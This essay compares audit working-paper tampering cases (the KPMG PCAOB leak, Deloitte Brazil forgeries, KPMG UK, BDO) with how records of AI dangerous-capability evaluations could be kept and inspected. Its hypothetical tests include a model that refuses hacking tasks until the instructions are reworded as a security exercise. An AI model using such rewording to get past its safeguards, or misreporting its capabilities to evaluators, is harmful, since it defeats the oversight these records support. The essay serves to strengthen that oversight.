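A firm that knows which audits inspectors will choose can improve those files and ignore the rest. Senior people at KPMG in the United States had lists of the audits the PCAOB had chosen to inspect three years in a row, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019). KPMG admitted the facts set out in the SEC's order.

### KPMG's leaked lists

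PCAOB inspectors faulted 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they read in 2013 (46%), up from 34% the year before. In 2015, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. He brought a hard drive of confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner, told him to be loyal only to KPMG and to remember where his paycheck came from.

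The 2015 list came too late to change the files, because KPMG had already locked all but two of them. Instead, Sweet told some partners why inspectors had picked their audits, so that they could prepare better answers. He also passed the PCAOB's selection criteria to a consultant KPMG had hired to predict the next year's choices.

In March 2016, Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader who had just missed a promotion, phoned his friend Cynthia Holder at KPMG and read her the names of 13 clients on the new inspection list. This time KPMG had issued the audit reports but was still within the 45 days then allowed for assembling the files. Over the next few weeks, Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the working papers for seven banks on the list and suggested edits to the audit teams. Another partner disguised the review as a routine follow-up on 35 bank audits.

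Inspectors had often criticised KPMG's work on banks' general allowances for bad loans, but in 2016 they had no comments on it. They classed two of the reworked audits as "positive quality events", meaning that the PCAOB wanted to learn what had made them so good. After KPMG admitted what had happened, the PCAOB inspected the audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the loan allowance work in six of them.

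If the seven reworked audits were otherwise like the ten replacements, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the six deficiencies may have concerned other parts of the allowance, and inspectors may have read the replacement files more suspiciously. Some of the edits may also have recorded real work that the teams had not written up, but they could not have improved the audits, because KPMG had already issued its opinions.

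In February 2017, Wada passed on a list of 47 clients while the audits were still under way. Sweet warned some of the partners, and one of them suspected that the firm had inside information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for illicit use of PCAOB data and widespread cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in 2019, and four others pleaded guilty.

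None of the six convictions survived. Wire fraud requires the theft of property. After an appeals court ruling in another case, prosecutors conceded that they had not proved the PCAOB's plans were property, because the plans had value only in the "exercise of regulatory power" (Law360's *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*). In December 2023, the appeals court sent Middendorf's and Wada's cases back for dismissal (King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*). The convictions of Holder, Sweet and two KPMG partners were also thrown out (Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*).

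KPMG's admissions still stand after these reversals, but people who leak inspection lists now face less risk of prosecution under the wire fraud law. The SEC also dropped its own cases against two people in the affair after finding that its enforcement staff had access to information meant for the staff who help decide cases (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Mix-Up Leads It to Drop Cases Tied to KPMG Cheating, Cochran* (2023)).

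### Rewritten papers at Deloitte Brazil

Auditors at Deloitte's Brazilian firm rewrote a file that had closed about a year earlier, whereas KPMG's American teams edited files that were still open. The PCAOB's *In the Matter of Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu Auditores Independentes* (2016) concerns the 2010 audit of Gol, a Brazilian airline listed in New York. The engagement partner gave a clean opinion although he knew Gol lacked support for some of the maintenance deposits it counted as assets.

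On 8 March 2012, the PCAOB told the firm that it would inspect this audit and named the areas it would review. Fieldwork began 18 days later. The partner and three colleagues altered 56 working papers from the audit and 14 from quarterly reviews. They hid the partner's acceptance of Gol's plan to write off the deposits gradually, and changed findings that some computer controls did not work. They also added an argument for Gol's treatment of a revenue error, based on an accounting rule that nobody on the team had considered until months after the audit.

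The PCAOB had chosen to inspect a second client's audit, and some of the CDs holding its working papers were missing. A partner altered drafts of the papers, had them burned onto new CDs and told a manager to set back his computer's clock so that the discs would look old. The firm assured inspectors that nobody had changed either file since it closed.

PCAOB investigators began looking into the Gol audit in October 2013. As late as 2015, they showed altered papers to two of the men who had altered them, without realising that the papers were forgeries. Both men said the papers were the originals.

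That account became untenable in October, when investigators confronted the engagement partner with evidence that someone had changed two presentations to Gol's audit committee. Clients normally have their own copies of such presentations, which makes changes easier to detect. Deloitte then compared the altered papers with the originals, which it still had, and reported all 70 changes. It continued to deny any changes to the second audit's files until February 2016, when investigators pointed out that some had modification dates long after the audit file had closed.

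One of the forgers had also recorded a senior partner telling him to get the evidence off his computer. The forger told the PCAOB about his recordings in January 2016, nearly two years after he made that one and two months after the firm put him on leave.

The firm paid $8 million, the PCAOB's largest penalty at the time, according to the Jim Hamilton Blog (2017). It also had to accept an independent monitor and stop taking on new US-listed clients until it had fixed its quality controls. The PCAOB initially sanctioned 12 people. It later also sanctioned the former chairman, who had agreed to keep misleading investigators, and the former chief executive (PCAOB, 2017).

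### New papers for British inspectors

Two KPMG audit teams in Britain produced false papers while the FRC was inspecting their work. One had audited the 2014 accounts of Regenersis, and the other the 2016 accounts of Carillion, a construction company that later collapsed. The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022) reports an independent tribunal's findings.

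For Regenersis, two managers helped create a paper on goodwill that described audit work the team had not done. For Carillion, the team produced minutes of meetings held at the end of the audit and a paper on how it had chosen construction contracts to test. The auditors told inspectors that these papers dated from the original audits and had been left off the file by oversight, according to Highley, Bubb Humfryes and Grantham (2023), in *The FRC Disciplinary Tribunal’s Decision in KPMG*. Inspectors were unlikely to detect from the papers alone that this account was false, since minutes and memos are easy to fake.

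City AM's *Junior KPMG auditor ‘should have questioned’ manager’s instructions, tribunal says* reported that a manager told a 25-year-old junior, Pratik Paw, to copy the minutes into an old document. The tribunal found that Paw had acted without integrity, though not dishonestly, and reprimanded him. It fined the Carillion audit partner £250,000 and excluded him from the accountancy institute for ten years. Three managers received smaller fines and exclusions of seven or eight years.

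KPMG had reported the matter itself, and the tribunal believed it would not otherwise have come to light. Partly for that reason, the tribunal cut the firm's fine from £20 million to £14.4 million. That discount is a weak incentive to confess, because on the fine alone, confessing would save money only if a firm thought the regulator had more than a 72% chance of finding out anyway. But a firm caught hiding forgeries might be fined well over £20 million, and KPMG may have cared more about its relationship with the FRC than about the discount.

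### More recent British cases

Between 2015 and 2019, a senior manager at BDO created false audit evidence and put partners' electronic signatures on audit reports without their approval. Unlike the earlier cases, this had nothing to do with impressing inspectors. BDO responded inadequately to internal reports that raised, or should have raised, doubts about her honesty. The FRC (2025) fined the firm £5.85 million after a settlement discount and sanctioned two former partners, who had failed to supervise 21 and 13, respectively, of the audits she worked on.

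The FRC's *Sanctions against Amanda Nightingale (née Cleaver)* (2024) says her clients were generally smaller private companies. FRC inspectors mostly look at larger ones. If an inspector had opened one of her files, the false evidence and the partner's signature might have made the work look real.

In July 2026, the FRC's *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* described an unnamed firm that deleted a potentially large number of an audit team's emails after an investigation had started. The firm gave no adequate explanation. The FRC did not call the deletion deliberate, and a badly run retention system could produce the same result.

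### Which safeguards worked

| Safeguard | Where it failed | Where it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the file | Deloitte Brazil altered papers after closing. KPMG's British teams offered papers from outside the file | KPMG in the US could not use the 2015 list to edit files it had already locked |
| Dates stored in computer files | A Deloitte manager set back his clock | Dates in other files exposed changes to the second Brazilian audit |
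| Secrecy about which audits inspectors will choose | PCAOB staff leaked KPMG's lists from 2015 to 2017 | |
| Reports by insiders | BDO did not respond properly | A partner's suspicion ended the KPMG leak, and recordings exposed senior partners in Brazil |
| Limits on staff who change sides | Holder passed information to KPMG before she joined it | |

In the three main cases, the false papers came to light because people talked or because the originals still existed somewhere. Nobody caught the fraud by reading the working papers as an inspector normally would. The closest anyone came was checking modification dates in Brazil, and by then investigators already knew that the firm had altered other papers.

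Locking audit files sooner would have made the 2016 leak much less useful. When Wada's list arrived on 28 March, KPMG could still edit any file whose audit report it had released since 12 February. Under today's 14-day limit, it could have edited only those released since 14 March. KPMG now goes further and locks its electronic files within two business days of the report. But locking doesn't help when a list arrives during the audit, as it did in 2017, and it protects only papers that are in the file. According to the PCAOB (2016), auditors at Deloitte's Mexican firm, where teams had closed files late for years, deleted and altered archived papers before an internal review and later showed the altered versions to PCAOB inspectors.

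The PCAOB's rules on staff leaving for audit firms also did little to prevent leaks. Holder had recused herself from KPMG matters while she looked for a job there, as SEC Actions' *KPMG Partner, PCAOB Official Guilty Stealing Board Inspection Schedules* notes, but she still sent Sweet a confidential document and told him about a cancelled inspection. Wada was assigned to another audit firm when he leaked KPMG's list. Both leaks would have been harder if the PCAOB had let inspectors open only the plans for firms they were working on. A one- or two-year ban on moving to an inspected firm might have deterred Sweet. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* alleges that Wada was seeking a job at KPMG when he leaked the data, so a ban might have deterred him too.

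Regulators can also look for evidence outside the audit file. The FRC's investigators now regularly read audit teams' emails, WhatsApp messages and Microsoft Teams chats, and sometimes find that these support the auditors' decisions. These messages are harder to forge convincingly because several people have copies. But investigators read them only after something has raised suspicion, and reading them for every inspected audit would cost far more than a week of fieldwork.

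### How common tampering is

These cases show that auditors can get false or reworked papers past inspectors, but not how often they do. In 2017, the PCAOB's enforcement director said that most of its actions for failure to cooperate involved altered working papers, according to the Jim Hamilton Blog. That statement covers only the cases the PCAOB caught, so it doesn't indicate how many the PCAOB missed.

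The known cases must understate the problem, and they probably overrepresent schemes that many people knew about. Suppose each person who knows about a forgery has a 5% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. A scheme known to 12 people would come out 46% of the time, while one known only to the partner and a junior would come out about 10% of the time. Small forgeries could therefore be much more common than big conspiracies and still hardly appear in the enforcement record, and a memo rewritten by a partner acting alone may never appear there.

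News coverage can make these cases seem more numerous than they are. The KPMG leak made headlines with the charges in 2018, the convictions and settlement in 2019, and the reversals in 2023 and 2024, so one scheme at one firm can look like several. The SEC's order describes reworked papers in seven bank audits, out of the thousands of audits the PCAOB has inspected at the largest US firms.

A regulator could estimate how often files are altered by checking a random sample of inspected files for changes made after they were closed. If it checked 300 and found no tampering, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. It would need copies made when each file closed and kept out of the audit team's reach, because a forger can change a file's dates as well as its contents. The check would still miss false papers that the team had written before closing.

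## What records AI evaluators keep and who may inspect them

AI evaluators, the people and organizations that test AI models and report what the models can do, also keep records of their work. But the standards for what they should record are new, and the state laws passed in 2026 deal mainly with AI developers and with who may work as an AI auditor.

### Testing for a dangerous capability

An evaluator first decides what to measure, such as whether a model can break into a company's network without human help. It then chooses tasks that stand in for this ability and writes a protocol covering the prompts, settings, tools the model may use, and scoring. Another AI model often does the scoring, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes.

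The evaluator also has to get the model to show what it can do, which is called elicitation. In a hypothetical test, a model gets 50 attempts at breaking into a practice network. It refuses 30 times because the instructions look criminal, and it fails the other 20. The evaluator rewrites the instructions as a security exercise, and the model breaks in four times. With better hacking tools, it breaks in 15 times. An evaluator who had stopped after the first round would have reported that the model could not break in.

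*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns about both this mistake and the opposite one. If an evaluator keeps adjusting its methods to suit one set of tasks, the score can overstate what the model can do on other tasks.

Even a well-run test can't show that a model will never succeed at a task. If the model fails all 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A criminal using a model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Before concluding from 50 failures that a model is "not capable", the evaluator has to judge how often an attacker would try and with what tools.

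An inspector would want to read that judgement closely, but the network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, although it says many of its practices apply to these tests.

### Finding out later that the evaluator was wrong

Someone who uses a model to plan an attack has no reason to tell the evaluator. Investigators who catch the attacker may not learn which model helped, or whether the attack would have worked without it. Developers also replace models quickly, so researchers may lose interest in an old model, or lose access to it, before anyone tests it more thoroughly.

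The arithmetic for restatements applies here too. Suppose an evaluator tests 12 models a year, a fifth of them have the dangerous capability, and one in ten of the capabilities it misses later comes to light. A careless evaluator who misses 60% of them would have one known failure about every seven years. By then it would have wrongly cleared about ten models. A careful evaluator who misses 10% would have one known failure about every 42 years. (All these figures are invented, and the true chance of discovery may be much lower.)

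The closest equivalent to a restatement of accounts is a later test in which someone elicits more capability from the same model. That shows the first finding was wrong, or at least too confident, but it doesn't show that the first evaluator was careless, because the second may have used tools that did not exist a year earlier. A reviewer would need the first evaluator's file to see what it had tried.

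The second evaluator also has to be sure it is testing the same model. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay by Fathom, which sponsored one of California's new laws, points out that the same input can produce different outputs depending on the model version, the settings or chance. If a model passes a test in March and fails it in June, the model may have changed in between.

An incident is more dramatic evidence, but it is harder to trace back to a test. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, generally within 72 hours. These include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and other harm from a catastrophic risk. A later test that only reveals a missed hacking ability would not normally count. The state's annual reports, due from 2029, will combine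 the incidents and leave out names, so outsiders could not use them to compare evaluators.

Researchers may also discover that a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, was faulty. If its answer key is wrong or its automatic grader rejects correct answers, a capable model can look weak. An evaluator who kept the model's full answers as well as its scores can regrade those answers without repeating the test, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model.

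### The evaluation file

The evaluation file contains the records of one AI evaluation, from the plan to the reasoning behind the conclusion. The table shows what someone who took no part in the test could learn from each record, and whether testing software can capture that record.

| Record | What a reader could check | Can software capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, with its date | Whether the evaluator set the pass mark before seeing the results | No, somebody has to write it |
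| Model version and settings | Whether this was the model that the developer released | Mostly, though the evaluator may have to trust the developer about the version |
| Prompts and tools | How hard the evaluator tried to make the model succeed | Yes |
| Full transcripts | Whether the model failed, refused or met a technical fault | Yes |
| Scoring code and scores | Whether the grader rejected correct answers | Yes |
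| Excluded runs | Whether the evaluator had good reasons to drop them | Yes, but the reasons need a note |
| Correspondence with the developer | Whether the developer influenced the test or the report | No |
| Reasoning to the conclusion | Whether the results support "not capable" | No |

Inspect, free testing software from the UK AI Security Institute, writes a log of each run, including the settings, the messages to and from the model, and the scores. An AI evaluator's file can be much better than an auditor's in this respect, because it can hold a complete transcript of the conversation with the model, while a memo about the hotel group's growth rate is the auditor's own account of a conversation with the managers.

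But a log does not record why the evaluator stopped trying. In the made-up test, the log of the first round would look complete, with 50 attempts and no successes. Under the network's guidance, evaluators who refine their methods should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair. A reader with that documentation could see whether an evaluator had tried to get around the 30 refusals or had just counted them as failures.

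Evaluators need to document excluded runs with the same care. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in four of 50 attempts, but the evaluator discards those four because someone had left a password on the network by mistake. That decision may be right, but if the file contains only the other 46 attempts, a reader will see only failures and won't know that the evaluator excluded any runs.

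An evaluator's e-mails with the developer matter because the developer usually controls access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for more rigorous outside checks on AI companies, reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The e-mails could show, for example, that an evaluator asked for four weeks of access and got only one week.

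### What evaluators and developers publish

The public sees much less than this. When developers release a model, they usually publish a model report, also called a system card, which summarises their safety tests. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) found in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that reports on chemical and biological tests often do not give outsiders enough information to vouch for the tests' quality. Their reporting standard, STREAM, has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of reporting they consider exemplary. Developers can use it as a checklist for writing reports, and outsiders can use it to assess them.

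A developer that met all 28 criteria would make its tests much easier to judge. But STREAM does not require anyone to compare the report with the underlying transcripts, so an evaluator could leave out the four successful break-ins and still write a clear, well-organised report about the other 46 attempts.

Several developers share many details of their evaluations with particular organisations, such as national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). This sharing is voluntary, and the developers choose who receives the details.

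Publishing all of an evaluator's records would be unwise because the transcript of a successful test on biological weapons might contain instructions for making one, and developers might train later models on published test questions, deliberately or not. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should make clear what a test is for and what kind of user it represents. The UK AI Security Institute describes the Canadian position as favoring "maximum transparency" while allowing evaluators to withhold sensitive data and methods for getting around a model's safeguards.

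The danger of publishing some transcripts is a good argument for confidential inspection like the PCAOB's. An inspector of AI evaluators could read those transcripts and report only whether they support the evaluator's conclusion.

### Standards for record-keeping

The organisations writing standards for AI evaluators have not settled how much to require. The UK AI Security Institute's record of a discussion among evaluators leaves open what evaluators should share and how flexible their report templates should be. In February 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was seeking public comment on draft best practices for automated benchmark tests, according to NIST (2026), and the international network's guidance builds on that draft. Independent evaluators also planned to release a standard for independent evaluations at the launch of their new association, according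 to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. According to the network's guidance, the code requires developers' model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means the results hold outside the test, and reproducibility means somebody else could repeat the test. Nobody can do that without knowing the prompts, tools, settings and model version, so the requirement implies fairly thorough records.

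Testing laboratories in other fields have followed a stricter version of this rule for years. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to record enough for someone to repeat a test under conditions as close as possible to the original. If the laboratory amends a record, it must keep the old version and note who made the change and when. Accreditation bodies visit laboratories to check their competence and look at their records, so laboratory accreditation is the nearest existing model for inspecting AI evaluators.

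Accreditors could confirm that an AI evaluator followed its method and kept its logs, but they would find it harder to say whether the method drew out everything the model could do. A laboratory that tests drinking water for lead can check its equipment on a sample with a known amount of lead, but an AI evaluator has no equivalent because no model's full abilities are known.

### Illinois and its annual audits

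Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement in the law, SB 315, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's safety and transparency rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

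The auditor checks the developer's compliance and does not have to test any models. But developers must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor may therefore read an AI evaluator's records if the developer has them.

However, the auditor may not be able to keep a proper file of its own. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer can restrict the auditor's note-taking, forbid copying and require the auditor to read documents at the developer's premises. The law also requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which for accountants include rules on working papers. An auditor can hardly produce papers that an experienced outsider could follow if the developer has stopped it from taking notes.

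The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, and must send the state a redacted copy. The law exempts the auditor's working papers from public records requests if the state comes to hold them, so legislators evidently expected that it might. But the rules on the annual audit do not require the auditor to keep those papers for any set time, and they do not provide for regular inspections of auditors.

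The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar safety laws for developers but do not require independent audits.

### California's registry and designated verifiers

California instead passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency will set up a registry of AI auditors by 2029, and only registered auditors will be allowed to do the audits the law covers. They must keep the documentation "necessary to demonstrate the basis" of their results for at least ten years, compared with the seven years the PCAOB requires.

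The rule is also weaker than the PCAOB's because it sets no date for closing the file, does not forbid later changes, and lets an auditor argue that discarded runs were not "necessary" to support the result. A US financial auditor must keep significant information that conflicts with the final conclusion. However, the rule does require the report to describe any material gaps in the auditor's access, so an auditor who got one week with a model instead of four would probably have to mention it.

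The agency may investigate a registered auditor after someone reports a violation and may obtain the information it reasonably needs. It can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the state's accountancy board investigates instead.

This system depends on complaints, and few people would be in a position to make one. A developer with a favourable result has little reason to complain, and the public cannot see the file. That leaves the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation. Insiders did expose the KPMG leak and senior partners at Deloitte Brazil, but a careless evaluator whose staff were loyal or equally careless would be unlikely to be reported.

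The registry may not cover many tests of dangerous capabilities. The law applies to audits of the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law, so it may not apply to an evaluator who only measures whether a model can hack a network.

The second law provides for "independent verification organizations", which the same agency will designate for their expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 2028 to work out the criteria and the procedures for suspending a designation. Those procedures must take account of poor documentation, misrepresentations in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Designated organisations will report on their methods every year.

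| | Record-keeping | How the state can check the evaluator or auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer keeps the full audit report while the model is in use plus five years | It receives a redacted copy of the report |
| California AB 1405 | The auditor keeps supporting documents for at least ten years | It can investigate after a report of a violation |
| California SB 813 | Poor documentation counts towards suspension | It reviews applications and receives annual reports on methods |

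None of these rules requires inspectors to read a regular sample of finished evaluations, as the PCAOB does with audits. SB 813 may leave the most room for such inspections, because the agency can hardly judge an organisation's documentation without reading some of it. But developers do not have to use a designated organisation, so evaluators could choose not to seek designation if the agency made inspections too unpleasant. Developers do have some reason to use one, since a court may consider an audit done to a recognised standard if somebody later sues over harm from the model.

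### Europe and the voluntary promises

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and to test the models itself. These powers apply mainly to developers, so the Commission could probably get an outside evaluator's report from the developer, but it might not get transcripts or internal notes that the evaluator had not given the developer.

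The EU is also still deciding who should count as a qualified outside evaluator. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, its AI Office asked experts which standards of independence and qualification such evaluators should meet. Rules of this kind, like California's registry, control who may do the work but don't show how well an evaluator did a particular test.

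In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators might see records that visiting auditors would not, such as early runs and internal disagreements. But neither the accord nor these promises give a regulator a legal right to read the evaluators' files.

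The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members are leading AI companies, says third-party assessments can confirm or supplement the companies' internal work "where appropriate". This wording leaves the decision about outside testing to developers.

### Proposals for an oversight board

Raji, Xu and colleagues proposed an oversight board for AI auditors in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), drawing on audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. They doubted that audits would make AI companies accountable without supporting institutions.

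The case for a board resembles the case for the PCAOB in 2002. Developers choose their evaluators and often pay them, and an evaluator known for unfavorable findings may lose access to the next model. Evaluators could review each other's files, as American accounting firms did before Enron, but they would have similar reasons to be lenient.

*Frontier AI Auditing* focuses on the earlier step of checking the developers. It calls for auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information so they can verify developers' safety claims and keep evaluating their systems and practices. It reports that most outside assessments now rely on public information and products. With the access it proposes, auditors would also produce much better files for a board to inspect.

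An inspection board might still be premature. The PCAOB inherited auditing standards that the profession had developed over decades, while AI evaluators are still debating what a report template should contain. Enforcing a detailed standard now could push evaluators towards methods that will soon be out of date. A simple duty to keep complete records would carry less of that risk and preserve the evidence for later inspectors.

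A board would also need people who understand the tests, and most such people work for developers, evaluators or government institutes. Some would probably move back to the organisations they had inspected, as Sweet moved from the PCAOB to KPMG. Government institutes also test models themselves, so an institute that inspected private evaluators would be judging its competitors' work by methods it had helped to write. Somebody else would have to inspect the institute's own files.

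## How an inspection of AI evaluators' files could work

Two recent proposals would copy parts of audit inspection for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the inspections. It proposes that an oversight body review some evaluations at random, some because of high stakes and some because of credible complaints.

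The table combines these ideas with lessons from auditing. Nobody has tried the whole scheme.

| Step | Borrowed from audit | Untested inference | No counterpart in auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Start from the evaluator's own dated plan | Inspection begins before the field has a settled standard |
| Closing the file | A deadline, and no deletions after it | Register each log on the day of the run | The developer's servers hold a second record of the runs |
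| Selection | Secret, partly by risk and partly at random | Read nearly every file at first | A field small enough to make that possible |
| Inspectors | Technical skill and no financial stake | Test inspectors with planted files | AI tools do much of the reading |
| Grade | Keep weak evidence apart from a wrong opinion | Give each its own mark | The claim is about the most a model can do, which nobody can fully confirm |
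| Reply, remedy and publication | A chance to contest the draft | Publish how many findings the inspectors withdrew | Inspectors can repeat the test themselves |

### A standard and a closed file

PCAOB inspectors check a file against auditing standards, but AI evaluation has no standards as settled as those. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of systems that combine AI with other components, found that criteria and auditors' roles varied so much that the audits looked more like evaluations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance described earlier, is more specific, at least about records.

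An inspector could begin with the evaluator's plan. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need before they start testing, and to justify any later change. An inspector can check this without knowing which testing method is best. But an evaluator could plan ten runs with one prompt, follow the plan exactly and learn very little. So the inspector must also judge whether the plan could support the claim, and evaluators will sometimes disagree with that judgement.

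The file should close within days of the report. Software can also make later changes easy to detect by computing a short digital fingerprint of each log, which no longer matches if anyone alters the log. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests such fingerprints for developers' AI systems. An evaluator could send the inspectors each log's fingerprint on the day of the run and keep the log itself. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents, but the inspectors could later use it to check whether they were reading the original. Setting back a computer's clock, as a Deloitte manager in Brazil did, would not help a forger because the inspectors would already have the fingerprint.

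Fingerprints can't reveal a run that the evaluator never registered, but the developer's servers might, since evaluators usually reach the model through them. If the servers recorded 130 sessions and the file contains 100, the inspector can ask about the other 30. Audit inspectors have no such check because they cannot see the company's books. The developer may want a clean result as much as the evaluator does, but the two would have to cooperate to hide a run.

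### Choosing files in a small field

If 10% of a large number of files are seriously deficient, the chance that *n* randomly chosen files include none of them is 0.9ⁿ. Ten inspections would miss them all 35% of the time. Inspectors would need to review 29 files to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

AI evaluators may not produce many files on dangerous capabilities in a year. If they produce 20 and two are seriously deficient, an inspector who reads ten at random has a 24% chance of missing both (10/20 × 9/19).

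| Files inspected, out of 20 | Chance of missing both deficient files |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 15 | 5.3% |
| 16 | 3.2% |

If two of 20 files are deficient, inspectors must review 16 to have at least a 95% chance of catching one, or 19 if only one file is deficient. In a small field, they may need to review nearly every file, especially if the one deficient file could concern the most dangerous model. An audit regulator, by contrast, can tolerate missing most deficient files as long as the risk of inspection keeps other auditors careful.

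If inspectors read nearly every file, a leaked inspection list would also be of little use to evaluators. Inspectors would still need to keep secret which parts of each file they planned to read, because evaluators who knew that inspectors always read the scoring and never the dropped runs would take more care over the scoring. Inspectors could choose some parts of every file at random.

Evaluators would be hard to compare even with complete coverage. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes the field as fragmented and concentrated in well-resourced places. If three evaluators each produced about seven of the 20 files, one bad file would change an evaluator's result by about 14 percentage points.

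### Inspectors, grades and replies

Inspectors need to understand the tests without having a stake in them, which is difficult when most experts already work in the field. Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a developer if they or their close family hold shares in it, and would not let the oversight body run its own evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. The same rules could apply to inspectors, but in such a small field a long waiting period might leave few people to hire. Security testers and forensic scientists could do some of the inspections, since much of the work is checking records.

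An inspectorate could also test its own inspectors by slipping files with known faults into their routine work. Forensic laboratories sometimes do this with simulated cases, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest doing it to AI evaluators. If inspectors caught 80% of the planted faults one year and 50% the next, a fall in the deficiency rate might only mean that they were missing more faults.

Kalkar and colleagues propose three grades: accepted, accepted with specified corrections, and materially deficient. Inspectors could usefully mark the evaluator's conclusion separately, as "no reason to doubt", "not established" or "wrong". The PCAOB makes a similar distinction when it identifies the deficient audits in which the opinion was wrong. Without a separate mark, the public might take a bad grade to mean that the model is dangerous, while the developer could dismiss it as a complaint about paperwork.

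The evaluator should be able to answer a draft finding, as audit firms can within 30 days. For disputes over an evaluation, Kalkar and colleagues suggest a panel of evaluators who took no part in it. A panel could also hear appeals against inspectors, but its members might be the evaluator's competitors, or might expect the same inspectors to review their own work soon. Publishing the number of findings withdrawn after a reply would help outsiders judge whether the inspectors had given in to pressure, and would have answered part of George Kramer's question about EY.

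Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, an evaluator whose conclusion is unsupported must reanalyse the data or test again at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated deficiencies cannot take new work. If a file suggests that a model already in use can do something dangerous, the inspectors should tell the developer and the government immediately, without waiting for the final grade.

The published report should name the evaluator and the model, unlike a PCAOB report, which leaves out the audited company's name. Outsiders need to know which safety claim is no longer supported. But if naming the model would help attackers, the inspectors could wait to name it until the developer has added safeguards.

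### One file, read through to a grade

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests whether a model can take control of the pumps in a simulated waterworks without human help. The evaluator reports that the model failed all 90 valid attempts and cannot do the task, but the logs contain 100 scored runs.

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The model tried throughout and failed | 30 |
| A software tool failed and the model gave up | 36 |
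| The model refused | 20 |
| The model ran out of its allowance while still making progress | 4 |
| The evaluator dropped the run | 10 |

Ninety genuine failures would put the upper limit on the success rate at 3.3%, at the 95% confidence level, but 30 put it at 9.5%. The inspector has to find out what went wrong in the other 70 runs before replying to the report's claim.

**Planned and actual runs.** The plan allowed each run five million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The evaluator cut this to two million after the first day and left no explanation. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI hacking agents kept improving as their token allowance grew. The evaluator may have run short of money, in which case its report should have claimed less.

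**Elicitation.** The evaluator tried three versions of the instructions. The model completed an average of two of the attack's eight stages with the first version, four with the second and five with the third. The evaluator then stopped, although the results were still improving. To support the word "cannot", the file should show that further reasonable changes made little difference.

In its guidance, the network also tells evaluators to adjust their methods on one set of tasks and report results from another. If this evaluator had used the same tasks for both, its score would probably have been too high. That error would be serious if the evaluator were reporting that a model *can* do something, but it is less serious here.

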